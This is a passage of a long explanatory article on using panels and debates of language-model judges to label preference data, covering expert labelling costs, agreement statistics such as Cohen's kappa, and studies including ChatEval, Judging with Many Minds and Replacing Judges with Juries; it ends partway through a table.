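# Multi-agent language-model systems for labelling preference data, and whether they reduce the need for expert labellers

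## Preference labels, expert labellers and groups of judging models

After a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, its developers train it further to answer questions in a way people find useful. Much of this training uses preference data, or records of which of two answers to the same question is better. People supplied the first records. Judging answers about medicine, law or software requires professional knowledge, and professionals are scarce and expensive, so developers let language models do part of the judging. Because a single model makes mistakes, some developers have several models judge the same answers and then combine the verdicts. They hope that the group will need less help from experts than one model would, or none.

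### What a preference label does

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers to compare. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A is yes, at the normal dose, with food to protect the stomach. Answer B is no, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. It suggests paracetamol instead, and adds that taking paracetamol regularly for several days can also strengthen warfarin's effect, so the clinic that monitors the dose should know. A clinician picks B, and the preference label is the record of that choice, sometimes with a score for how much better B is.

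A layperson might well pick A because it is short and reassuring. Its advice about food is sound but misses the danger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Real datasets contain many items where this could happen. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reprints one about someone with a shellfish allergy, in which the user asks whether three shrimp would be fine. The candidate answer advises against it but calls a serious consequence very unlikely.

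Labels usually enter training through a reward model, a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(B is better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

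Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labelled winner. If B scores two points above A and the label is B, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so the correction is small. If the label is A, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so the correction is large. When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore harms it more than a correct label helps it. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the main model by reinforcement learning.

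Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pair to train the main model without a reward model. It raises the model's probability of producing B relative to A, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. With either method, the label alone determines which answer the training favours.

### What experts cost

Three kinds of people produce human labels. An expert labeller has professional knowledge of the subject. A trained annotator has been taught the labelling task, and often tested on it, but does not need to know the subject. A crowd worker does small paid tasks through an online platform.

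Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, gives its average rate as $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Individual rates vary widely. Two reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour for their work on the Chinese legal benchmark *LexPilot* (2026), while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys.

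*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that people compare about six pairs of pieces of code an hour when they also write down their reasons. At that pace, Mercor's average hourly rate comes to roughly $14 for one person's opinion on a pair, or $43 for three opinions. Lambert's textbook puts human preference labels in general at $1 to more than $10 each, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o at under a cent.

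That last comparison slightly understates the cost of using models, since stronger models cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated $0.36 per example for sentiment labelling with GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 for three crowd workers' opinions combined. Using a group of judges multiplies the cost by the number of judges, which can eliminate the saving over crowd workers, though even nine judges would cost far less than a $43 expert label.

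### Two designs under one name

Researchers use "multi-agent" for two different arrangements. In a panel, which many papers call a jury, each judge receives the prompt and the two answers and returns a verdict without seeing the others' verdicts. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, then combines the verdicts into one label. The judges may be different models, or they may differ only in their roles, meaning the instructions that give each one a standpoint or a task. The role prompts in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) include a technical specialist who focuses on factual precision, a "concision champion", an arts critic and an everyday user. Each returns A or B, and the everyday user's verdict has four times the normal weight, which is defensible for general chat but would be a strange choice for the warfarin question.

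A panel of judges can be more accurate than a single judge because a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90%. The gain is smaller when several judges make mistakes on the same items, known as correlated errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise and more bias. Voting averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

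In a debate, the judges read one another's verdicts and reasons and may revise their own, sometimes over several rounds, before they vote or one judge makes the final decision. A judge that overlooked the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen could learn of it from another judge's reasons. But a fluent defence of Answer A can also persuade judges that had labelled the pair correctly to change their verdicts, and after the discussion the verdicts no longer count as separate opinions. Evidence that panels work therefore does not show that debates work, and when a paper reports a gain from "multiple agents", readers need to check which of the two it used.

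### Three meanings of needing experts less

The claim that a system reduces reliance on experts is just as vague. In its weakest sense, it means that experts still label but supply a smaller share of the dataset. Such mixed datasets go back to 2022, when, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic trained a reward model on harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from people. A more recent variant is escalation, in which the system passes only selected items to a human labeller. To support this kind of claim, developers have to show that a model trained on the mixed labels performs as well as one trained only on expert labels.

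In a stronger sense, reducing the need for expert labellers means leaving all the labelling to machines and using experts only to check it. The evaluation project *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) had 18 experts, about two per discipline, independently judge the output of 13 models, and then measured how well a model judge agreed with them. This approach can save a great deal of expert labelling, because checking a few hundred items may be enough to validate a million unchecked ones, provided the checked items resemble the rest. The saving can also be smaller than it appears, because experts may still be needed at other stages. *LLMEval-Fair* paid other experts $48,700 to annotate and clean its data.

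In the strongest sense, reducing the need for expert labellers means using none at all. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trace this approach back to UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023 in which GPT-4 replaced human labellers. They object that GPT-4's accuracy caps the quality of the data. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, and it is also known to favour its own answers.

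But the earlier datasets that relied on people had used crowd workers and volunteers, so replacing them with GPT-4 removed no experts and is weak evidence that a model could replace a clinician. In 2025 Wang and colleagues knew of no study that compared language models playing specialists with real specialists on preference labels. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists and took this as a sign that expert labels were still valuable. The advertisements that PYMNTS describes suggest that the demand remained in October 2026.

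### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Nearly every test of a judge comes down to agreement with a reference label, the label that the testers treat as correct. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which judge and reference match. It can mislead badly when one answer wins most of the time, because two labellers who choose carelessly but share a habit will match often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

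kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Take two labellers who agree on 83 of every 100 pairs. If each picks A half the time, they would agree by chance on 50%, and kappa is 0.33 / 0.50, or 0.66. If each picks A 90% of the time, chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa falls to 0.01 / 0.18, about 0.06. Spread over 200 pairs, the two cases look like this:

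| | Each picks A 50% of the time | Each picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 83 pairs | 163 pairs |
| Both pick B | 83 pairs | 3 pairs |
| They differ | 34 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Despite the 83% figure, the right-hand column shows that the two labellers rarely agreed on B. At least one of them picked B on 37 pairs, but both picked it on only three. If B marks unusual cases, such as dangerous answers that look fine, the labellers barely agree on which cases those are.

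Kappa can also mislead when almost every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs met the design rules of a benchmark. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0. A low kappa on lopsided data can mean poor labelling or an easy task, so a reader needs the raw agreement, the kappa and the balance of the labels.

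### Human labels differ from one another

"Agreement with humans" may refer to very different groups of people in different papers. HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the more carefully labelled datasets, with more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five people labelled each pair on a scale from −3 to +3 and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Labellers needed a degree in a relevant subject for science questions and work experience as software engineers for code. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted so that large disagreements count for more than small ones.

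Dsouza and Kovatchev instead gave 720 pairs to 33 students on a graduate computer science course after an hour of training. Two students labelled each pair. They made the same choice on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

Better labellers explain some of that gap, but so does the filtering of labels and pairs. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the sharpest disagreements, about 13% of the total, their students' kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. Doing well against filtered labels shows that a judging model can handle the pairs people find clear.

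Labellers who describe themselves as experts are not always more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several, local students were right 80.8% of the time and beat crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English. People's choices can also change over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their choices after three days, on identical pairs and with their earlier answers hidden, and they chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Those pairs were largely a matter of personal taste, and a pharmacist's judgments about warfarin, for example, are presumably more consistent.

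*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest comparison of experts, crowd workers and judging models. The study used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had already scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers had two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries, and used the median expert score as the reference. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and suits ordered scales. A negative alpha means that two sources disagree systematically. The last column gives the average alpha when each expert is compared with the other two.

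| Criterion | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

On coherence, consistency and relevance, both judges came far closer to the experts than the crowd workers did, so replacing the crowd workers with either model would have brought the labels for this task closer to expert opinion. On relevance, the judges did about as well as an individual expert. The study is a limited guide to harder fields because it concerns scores for single summaries, not choices within pairs, and because expertise in summarisation is very different from the expertise needed to practise medicine.

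Fluency is the exception, even though it looks like the easiest criterion to judge. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time. Gemma 3 matched them on 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. When the models differed from the experts, they usually scored too low. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to this. The instructions told the judges to penalise formatting problems, and every summary in the set is in lower case, which the experts evidently decided to overlook.

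The experts' scoring standard also changed between rounds. In the first round they agreed with one another less (0.41) than the crowd workers did (0.49), and their agreement reached 0.71 only after a second, corrective round. The crowd workers were consistent with one another because they gave much the same score on all four criteria. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that the group is right, whether its members are people or models. Labels that Dsouza and Kovatchev derived from two small language models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75 but matched the students' labels only moderately.

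Agreement with a reference label has the same weakness. If the reference is right on 90 of 100 pairs, a judge that is right on all 100 will agree with it on only 90. A judge that has learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, could agree on all 100 and would rank higher on agreement. Testers can check some reference labels against outside facts, such as a documented drug interaction or whether a program runs. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, the only available check is often another expert.

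## ChatEval and later tests of judges with assigned roles

When no second expert is available to check a label, a developer can tell a language model to judge as a scientist, a critic or a member of the public would. This takes a few lines of text and no extra training. Most work on judges with roles goes back to *ChatEval*, in which Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of one model different roles and had them discuss a pair of answers. They reasoned that careful human evaluation often relies on several annotators working together, so a group of models with different points of view might notice things that one model overlooks.

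### How a ChatEval debate works

Every judge receives the same template. It contains a question and two answers, and asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail before scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Two slots in the template change from judge to judge: the discussion so far and the role. In the conference version of *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) print five roles:

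- The General Public is an interested reader who follows the story and has to think independently.
- The Critic checks for fluent writing and clear wording, questions the other judges' verdicts, and offers an alternative when two answers seem level.
- The News Author checks consistency with the original article.
- The Psychologist studies human behaviour and mental processes.
- The Scientist has a background in scientific method and problem-solving.

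Chan and colleagues modelled ChatEval's judge roles on ones that Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 for judging summaries, and the wording still reflects that task. ChatEval's main test, however, uses open-ended questions, which have no story to follow or article to check.

The judges can comment in three orders. In the one-by-one order, they take turns, and each sees everything that came before. In simultaneous talk, they all comment at once and see one another's comments only in the next round, so no judge gains an advantage from going first. The third order adds a model that summarises each round, and the judges see the summary instead of the full discussion. The judges don't have to agree. The system takes a majority vote if they pick a winner and averages their scores if they give scores. By default, ChatEval used two judges, two rounds and the one-by-one order, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo)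 or GPT-4 playing every role.

Chan and colleagues publish a debate among three judges over two answers to a question about the most effective ways to deal with stress. Answer 1 lists seven: exercise, relaxation techniques such as meditation and yoga, sleep, diet, time with other people, time management and professional help. Answer 2 gives mostly the same advice in eight points, with a short introduction.

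The first judge, Alice, leans towards Answer 2, saying it is more detailed and covers mindfulness, social support and relaxation techniques such as massage. Bob agrees that it is more detailed but notes that Answer 1 is more concise, and asks whether that might make it more useful. Carol says the two are equally valuable because some readers want brevity and others want detail. In the second round, Alice still leans towards Answer 2, Bob finds it hard to say which is better, and Carol agrees with Bob. The result is a tie, which matches the human label.

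The judges reached a tie without learning much about the answers. Answer 1 also recommends meditation, deep breathing and time with friends and family, so most of what Alice credited to Answer 2 appears in both. Neither Bob nor Carol corrects this in the published transcript. The argument that changed the verdict was that some people prefer short answers, which would apply to almost any two answers of different lengths. Even when a tie is correct, it doesn't give a developer a preferred answer to train on.

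### ChatEval's gain over a single judge

The main test used 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Three human annotators had labelled every pair, and their majority vote was the reference label. Besides the single judge and the debate, Chan and colleagues tried a panel whose judges had different roles but did not talk to one another. The figures are averages over five runs.

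| | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT kappa | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 53.7% | 0.27 | 60.8% | 0.36 |
| Panel with roles | 55.5% | 0.29 | 61.5% | 0.38 |
| Debate with roles | 60.0% | 0.30 | 63.8% | 0.40 |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points with ChatGPT and 3.0 with GPT-4, which is about five of the 80 questions for ChatGPT and two or three for GPT-4. The gain was stable when the runs were repeated, but repeated runs can't show whether it would carry over to new questions. With only 80 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 11 points either way. The margin on the difference between two methods is probably smaller, because both judged the same questions, but a gain of two or three questions is still weak evidence.

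ChatGPT's kappa also rose much less than its accuracy. The kappa formula implies that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 37% to 43%. This happens when a judge gives the most common labels more often, so part of the gain in accuracy probably came from that shift.

Individual annotators matched the majority on 68.8% to 76.3% of questions, a higher rate than any version of ChatEval achieved. The annotators' figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

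To test whether the roles mattered, Chan and colleagues replaced both role descriptions with the same sentence, which told each judge that it was an annotator and one of the referees. Accuracy fell from 60% to 53.8%, the same as for one judge. They conclude that diverse roles are essential, but the test involved only ChatGPT, and the difference is again five questions out of 80. Almost any difference between the prompts might also have helped, whatever points of view the roles described. Two copies of one model with the same instructions, and with randomness set to a minimum, will tend to write nearly the same thing, which leaves them little to discuss.

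In another test, closer to the idea of a simulated expert, Chan and colleagues assembled groups of specialists for particular kinds of question. The coding group included a judge told that it was Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. The coding, writing and knowledge groups each matched or beat the other groups in their own category. The 80 questions cover many categories, so each comparison rests on only a few questions.

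In the first version of the paper, accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with a fifth, and extra rounds did not steadily improve it. Speaking in turn at first seemed the best order, with 60% accuracy against 55% for the other two. The later version tested the orders with different numbers of judges and rounds, and all three peaked between 60.0% and 62.5%.

Results were mixed on a second dataset, in which people had scored replies in conversations. With GPT-4, the debate raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.658 to 0.684. (A rank correlation is 1 when two sources put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Most of the improvement came from naturalness, where the correlation rose from 0.532 to 0.630. On groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied with the conversation, it fell from 0.774 to 0.722, while the panel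 without discussion reached 0.781. The fall in groundedness is the more worrying result for a label that depends on a fact, like the one in the warfarin example.

The GPT-4 debate cost $12.30 for all 80 questions, against $2.90 for one GPT-4 judge and $90 for the human labels. A debate between ChatGPT judges cost $0.41 and scored within a point of the single GPT-4 judge, which makes it the best value. The human labels cost about $1.13 per question, a price typical of ordinary annotators, so ChatEval did not test whether a debate can replace a $43 expert label.

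### Roles drawn from documents

MAJ-Eval, described in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to such a test. The system creates the judges' roles from documents about the task, such as research papers, rather than relying on handwritten ones, and each judge assesses different qualities. The judges then debate in groups. On tasks in education and medicine, the system's ratings were closer to human experts' ratings than those of conventional automatic measures and existing model judges.

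This design has a clear advantage over ChatEval's. A research paper can supply a criterion that neither the developer nor the model would have thought of, and a developer who moves to a new field needs new documents but doesn't have to write new roles by hand. The gain over existing judges could still come from the documents, the use of several judges or the discussion, and a developer would want to know which of these helped before deciding what to copy.

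*DEBATE*, by Kim, Kim and Yoon, assigns a different kind of role, the devil's advocate. They argue that a single judge's biases, such as a preference for certain text structures, limit it, and a judge assigned to object might expose them. Such a judge could also object to correct verdicts.

### A critic can make verdicts less stable

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested how a critic's objections affect a judge's biases. They used two of ChatEval's roles, a structure several other projects had adopted, including one that builds preference data. The General Public gives a first verdict. The Critic criticises it and scores the answers itself. The General Public then keeps or revises its verdict, which becomes final after three rounds.

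To measure bias, they ran each debate once on the original prompt and once after a change that should make no difference. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. For position bias, they swapped the two answers. For length bias, they replaced one answer with a longer version that was no better. For bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers. For reasoning bias, they asked the judge to work through the task before looking at the answers. They used 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from 30 models, and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, which draws on preference datasets with human labels.

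The table shows position consistency on MT-Bench when the judge was R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open model.

| Critic | Before the debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| The same model as the judge | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

Before the debate, swapping the answers changed the judge's verdict on about 109 of the 480 pairs. After one round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, it changed the verdict on about 195, even though DeepSeek-V3 judging alone had the highest position consistency of the four models, at 0.821. Across nine combinations of judge and critic, both datasets and all four biases, the first round lowered consistency by about 8 points on average. The loss ranged from about 4 points for bandwagon bias to 11 for reasoning bias, and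 later rounds barely changed it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but this result may depend on how they instructed the critic. They told the critic to find weaknesses in every verdict and to make at least two critical points about each, wording they had strengthened because smaller models did not criticise reliably. A critic that has to object will argue against whichever answer the judge prefers. If it argues well, the judge's verdict will depend partly on which answer the critic happened to attack. Debate might amplify bias much less if the critic were free to agree.

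In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues used a critic with PINE, a method that alters a model's internal workings so that the order of the answers cannot affect it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on MT-Bench, position consistency rose from 0.793 before the debate to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. It had fallen to 0.667 when the critic was a second copy of GPT-4o-mini. So the critic's own sensitivity to order seems to matter as well as its instruction to object. But PINE ran on an older model, Qwen1.5, which may have been less persuasive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge on CALM-Alignment, consistency fell from 0.823 to 0.788 after three rounds even with the PINE critic.

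A meta-judge was much less harmful. In this arrangement, several models judge the pair separately, and another model reads their verdicts and reasons, then selects the best verdict or writes its own. Consistency fell by 1.4 points on average compared with a single judge, and position consistency did not fall. With four models' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini reached a position consistency of 0.854 on CALM-Alignment, against 0.793 on its own. With only two verdicts, meta-judges did slightly worse than single judges.

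Much of this is probably because the judges give their verdicts separately and never have to answer an objection. However, the meta-judge wasn't good at identifying the most reliable verdict. When the pool included the PINE model, the meta-judge selected PINE's verdict less often than random choice would.

None of these figures measures accuracy. A judge that always picked the worse answer would have a perfect consistency rate. The problem is greatest for reasoning bias, because a judge that changes its verdict after working through the task may have corrected a mistake. Length bias on CALM-Alignment is easier to interpret, since Ma and colleagues lengthened only the answer that people had rejected. A judge that switches from the preferred answer to the lengthened one has almost certainly made an error.

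### Why a lenient judge did not cancel a strict one

A developer might avoid the forced objections by making one judge too harsh and another too generous, then averaging their scores so that their errors cancel. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Consensus* by comparing the averaged scores with human scores.

The strict judge had to assume that a text had flaws and give high scores only on clear evidence. The lenient judge had to look for strengths and, on essays, give at least 3 out of 5 unless it found an obvious flaw. The judges first scored the text separately. Over four more rounds, they read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own. The final score was the average of their last scores.

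Song and colleagues used 600 Korean essays, each scored by two trained annotators, and 700 news summaries, each scored by three. They repeated the experiment with six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen 3.5. Error in the table is the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the human score on a five-point scale, with more weight on large misses. Lower error and higher rank correlation are better.

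| Condition | Essay error | Essay rank correlation | Summary error | Summary rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

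On average, the single judge did best on every measure. Adding a lenient partner to the strict judge reduced its error only slightly, but giving both judges neutral instructions removed most of it.

Averaging failed for two reasons. First, the strict role lowered scores far more than the lenient role raised them. People gave the essays an average of 3.49. The strict judge alone averaged 0.75 below that, and the lenient judge alone only 0.09 above it. The prompts help to explain the difference. The lenient judge's floor of 3 does not push scores above the human average, while the strict judge's assumption that every essay is flawed pushes them well below it. Without any discussion between the judges, their average would have been 0.33 too low.

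Second, the discussion favoured the strict judge. The pair finished 0.59 below the human average, well below the midpoint between the two judges' scores. Both judges had instructions to move towards the other where the evidence justified it, but the strict judge could accept only strengths it could verify in the essay, while the lenient judge had to lower any high score that lacked evidence. Pointing to a spelling mistake or a missing conclusion is easier than proving that an argument is good, so the lenient judge probably had to concede more.

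The two judges often agreed quickly on the wrong score. With Qwen 3.5 9B, their essay scores started a full point apart, but after one exchange they were within a tenth of a point of each other and well below the human average. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the debate. Judges using the largest Gemma model also moved towards agreement, but their average stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, and their error was no worse than a single judge's. Song and colleagues had suspected that seeing each other's numbers might be distorting the judges' scores, but hiding the numbers made the results worse. The final gap between the judges on essays roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39 points.

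Using different models for the two roles did not solve the problem either, as none of the four combinations had a lower error than the largest Gemma model judging alone. The worst combination, with the smaller Qwen model as the strict judge, had an essay error of 1.143, compared with 0.528 for the Gemma model.

For preference labels, rank correlations matter more than errors, because a judge that takes half a point off both answers in a pair still picks the same winner. Song and colleagues scored texts one at a time, not in pairs. Their strict judge alone raised the essay error by half but ranked the essays almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.499 against 0.504. The lenient judge alone had a lower error than the single judge on both tasks, mainly because people had scored generously, but it ranked the texts less well.

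The debate did worsen the ranking, and on essays the roles were not the main cause. Debate between two neutral judges lowered the rank correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, two-thirds of the whole drop to 0.424. Nearly all of that loss came from the two smaller Gemma models. The largest Qwen model ranked both essays and summaries slightly better after a neutral debate. On summaries, the opposed roles did most of the harm, and neutral debate did very little. Song and colleagues blame asymmetric roles for the poor results, which is right for the errors. Their data also suggest keeping small models out of debates when the task is to choose between two answers.

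### When a role adds information

In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) got a better result from a group of judges without giving them roles. They wanted to measure how convincingly a model can play an ordinary person in a simulated social scene. Three different models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small 3.2, each scored eight qualities of the performance, and the system averaged the scores. If the judges disagreed too much on a quality, GPT-4o-mini acted as a referee and set the final score using the judges' scores, reasons and supporting excerpts. The judges never revise their scores, so although Shi and colleagues call this a debate, it works more like a panel with a meta-judge for disputes.

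Four graduate annotators with experience of role-playing or simulation provided the reference scores. The group's scores correlated with theirs at 0.683, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B alone, 0.484 for Mistral and 0.330 for DeepSeek-R1. In Shi and colleagues' table, the group agreed better with people on only four of the eight qualities, although they write that it did so on all eight. Qwen3-32B alone did clearly better than the group on immersion, behavioural coherence and richness of interaction.

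A lead of 0.014 over the best judge is too small to justify running four models instead of one if the developer already knows which judge is best. A developer who doesn't know could easily have chosen DeepSeek-R1, and using the group protects against that mistake. Two much weaker judges did not lower the average, which is mildly encouraging because a panel needs judges that make different errors, and this result suggests that some of their errors differed from Qwen's.

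Different models can make different mistakes because their training differs, whereas a role changes a model's instructions but not its knowledge. A role adds information when it leads the judge to check something relevant to which answer is better that it would otherwise have skipped. Telling the judge to be strict doesn't do this, because the strictness applies equally to both answers, and neither does telling it to disagree, because that doesn't specify what to look for. ChatEval's general-purpose roles seem to have had a small effect by themselves, since its panel with roles but no discussion beat the single judge by less than two points.

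Roles that fit the item being judged look more promising. The system in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) creates new personas for each argument it scores, and it outperformed strong alternatives on two datasets. A developer can also have each judge score a single quality. Both designs give each judge something specific to examine. To test whether the roles help, the developer can run the same judges with neutral instructions and check the pairs on which the winner changes.

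Assigning a judge a role cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judging systems, reports that groups of judges reduce the bias of a single judge, but that an ordinary judge cannot look up evidence missing from its prompt. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, telling a judge to act as a pharmacist could help if the model knows about the interaction but would otherwise have focused on tone and length. If the model doesn't know about the interaction, it will miss it whether it plays a pharmacist, a critic or a scientist, and the judge needs a drug reference or a human pharmacist.

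## One judge, a panel or a debate: a comparison on the same preference data

Giving a judge a role cannot supply a fact that its model lacks, but adding judges built on other models might. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for doing this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most testers who used a model as a judge used GPT-4 alone. The team, from the AI company Cohere, tried a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

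Most of the tests were about factual correctness rather than preference. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The majority verdict became the panel's label. Cohere's in-house annotators judged the same answers, and the table shows each judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member alone | Panel |
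|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about an eighth as much. Voting contributed little to its lead, since the best member alone did almost as well as the panel, and slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4 also had an unsuitable prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

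Verga and colleagues ran one test with pairs of answers, using 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The panel's ranking of the competing models was closer to the voters' than GPT-4's was, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.817. But a ranking averages over hundreds of verdicts, so it can be right even if many of them are wrong. In a training set, each wrong verdict would be a wrong label. They left the question of how to choose a panel's members to later work.

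### Six models and three ways to ask

Arif, Farid and colleagues wanted to build a preference dataset without human labellers. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (2024), they first compared a single judge, a panel and a debate on pairs that people had already labelled. Their six models were Gemma 2 9B and 27B from Google, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

The first test compared three prompt formats on the Alpaca-Eval dataset. In direct comparison, the judge sees both answers and picks one or declares a tie. In independent scoring, it scores each answer out of 10 in a separate conversation. In combined scoring, it sees both answers and scores each of them. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.372 for direct comparison, 0.249 for independent scoring and 0.382 for combined scoring out of 10.

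All six models did worst with independent scoring. Arif and colleagues think this is because the judge has to reset its standard for every answer. They also told the judge to begin by "comparing the two responses" but gave it only one, which may also have contributed. Changing the scale to 5 or 100 points made little difference to combined scoring, and they used the 10-point version for the single judges and panels in the rest of the study.

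The panels were every possible group of two to six models, 57 in all. Each debate used one model, which played three of ChatEval's roles: the Psychologist, the General Public and the Critic. The comparison covers all three designs on Fair-Eval, PandaLM-Eval and MT-Bench. Fair-Eval is the set of 80 questions from ChatEval's main test, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-13B. The other two sets are larger and cover more models. The table gives kappa with the human labels.

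| Method | Fair-Eval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best panel for each set | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o in debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

The best panel beat GPT-4o on two of the three sets, by only 0.019 on MT-Bench and by 0.101 on Fair-Eval. The Fair-Eval lead is larger partly because GPT-4o was a weak choice for that set. Gemma 2 27B, the best single judge there, reached 0.389, which was 0.039 below the panel.

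Debate did worse than the best panel on every set. Compared with the same model judging alone, it raised kappa in seven of 18 cases (six models on three sets). It helped four of the six models on Fair-Eval, where ChatEval had first reported a gain, but helped in only three of the 12 cases on the other two sets. ChatEval's result therefore mostly holds up with newer models on the same 80 questions, but it usually doesn't extend to other questions. Even on Fair-Eval, debate cut Llama 3.1 8B's kappa from 0.206 to 0.080.

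### The winning panels did not transfer

A developer has to choose a panel before labelling new data, so a panel that performs best on one set is useful only if it also does well on others. The next table shows how the best panel from each set performed on all three.

| Judges | Fair-Eval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
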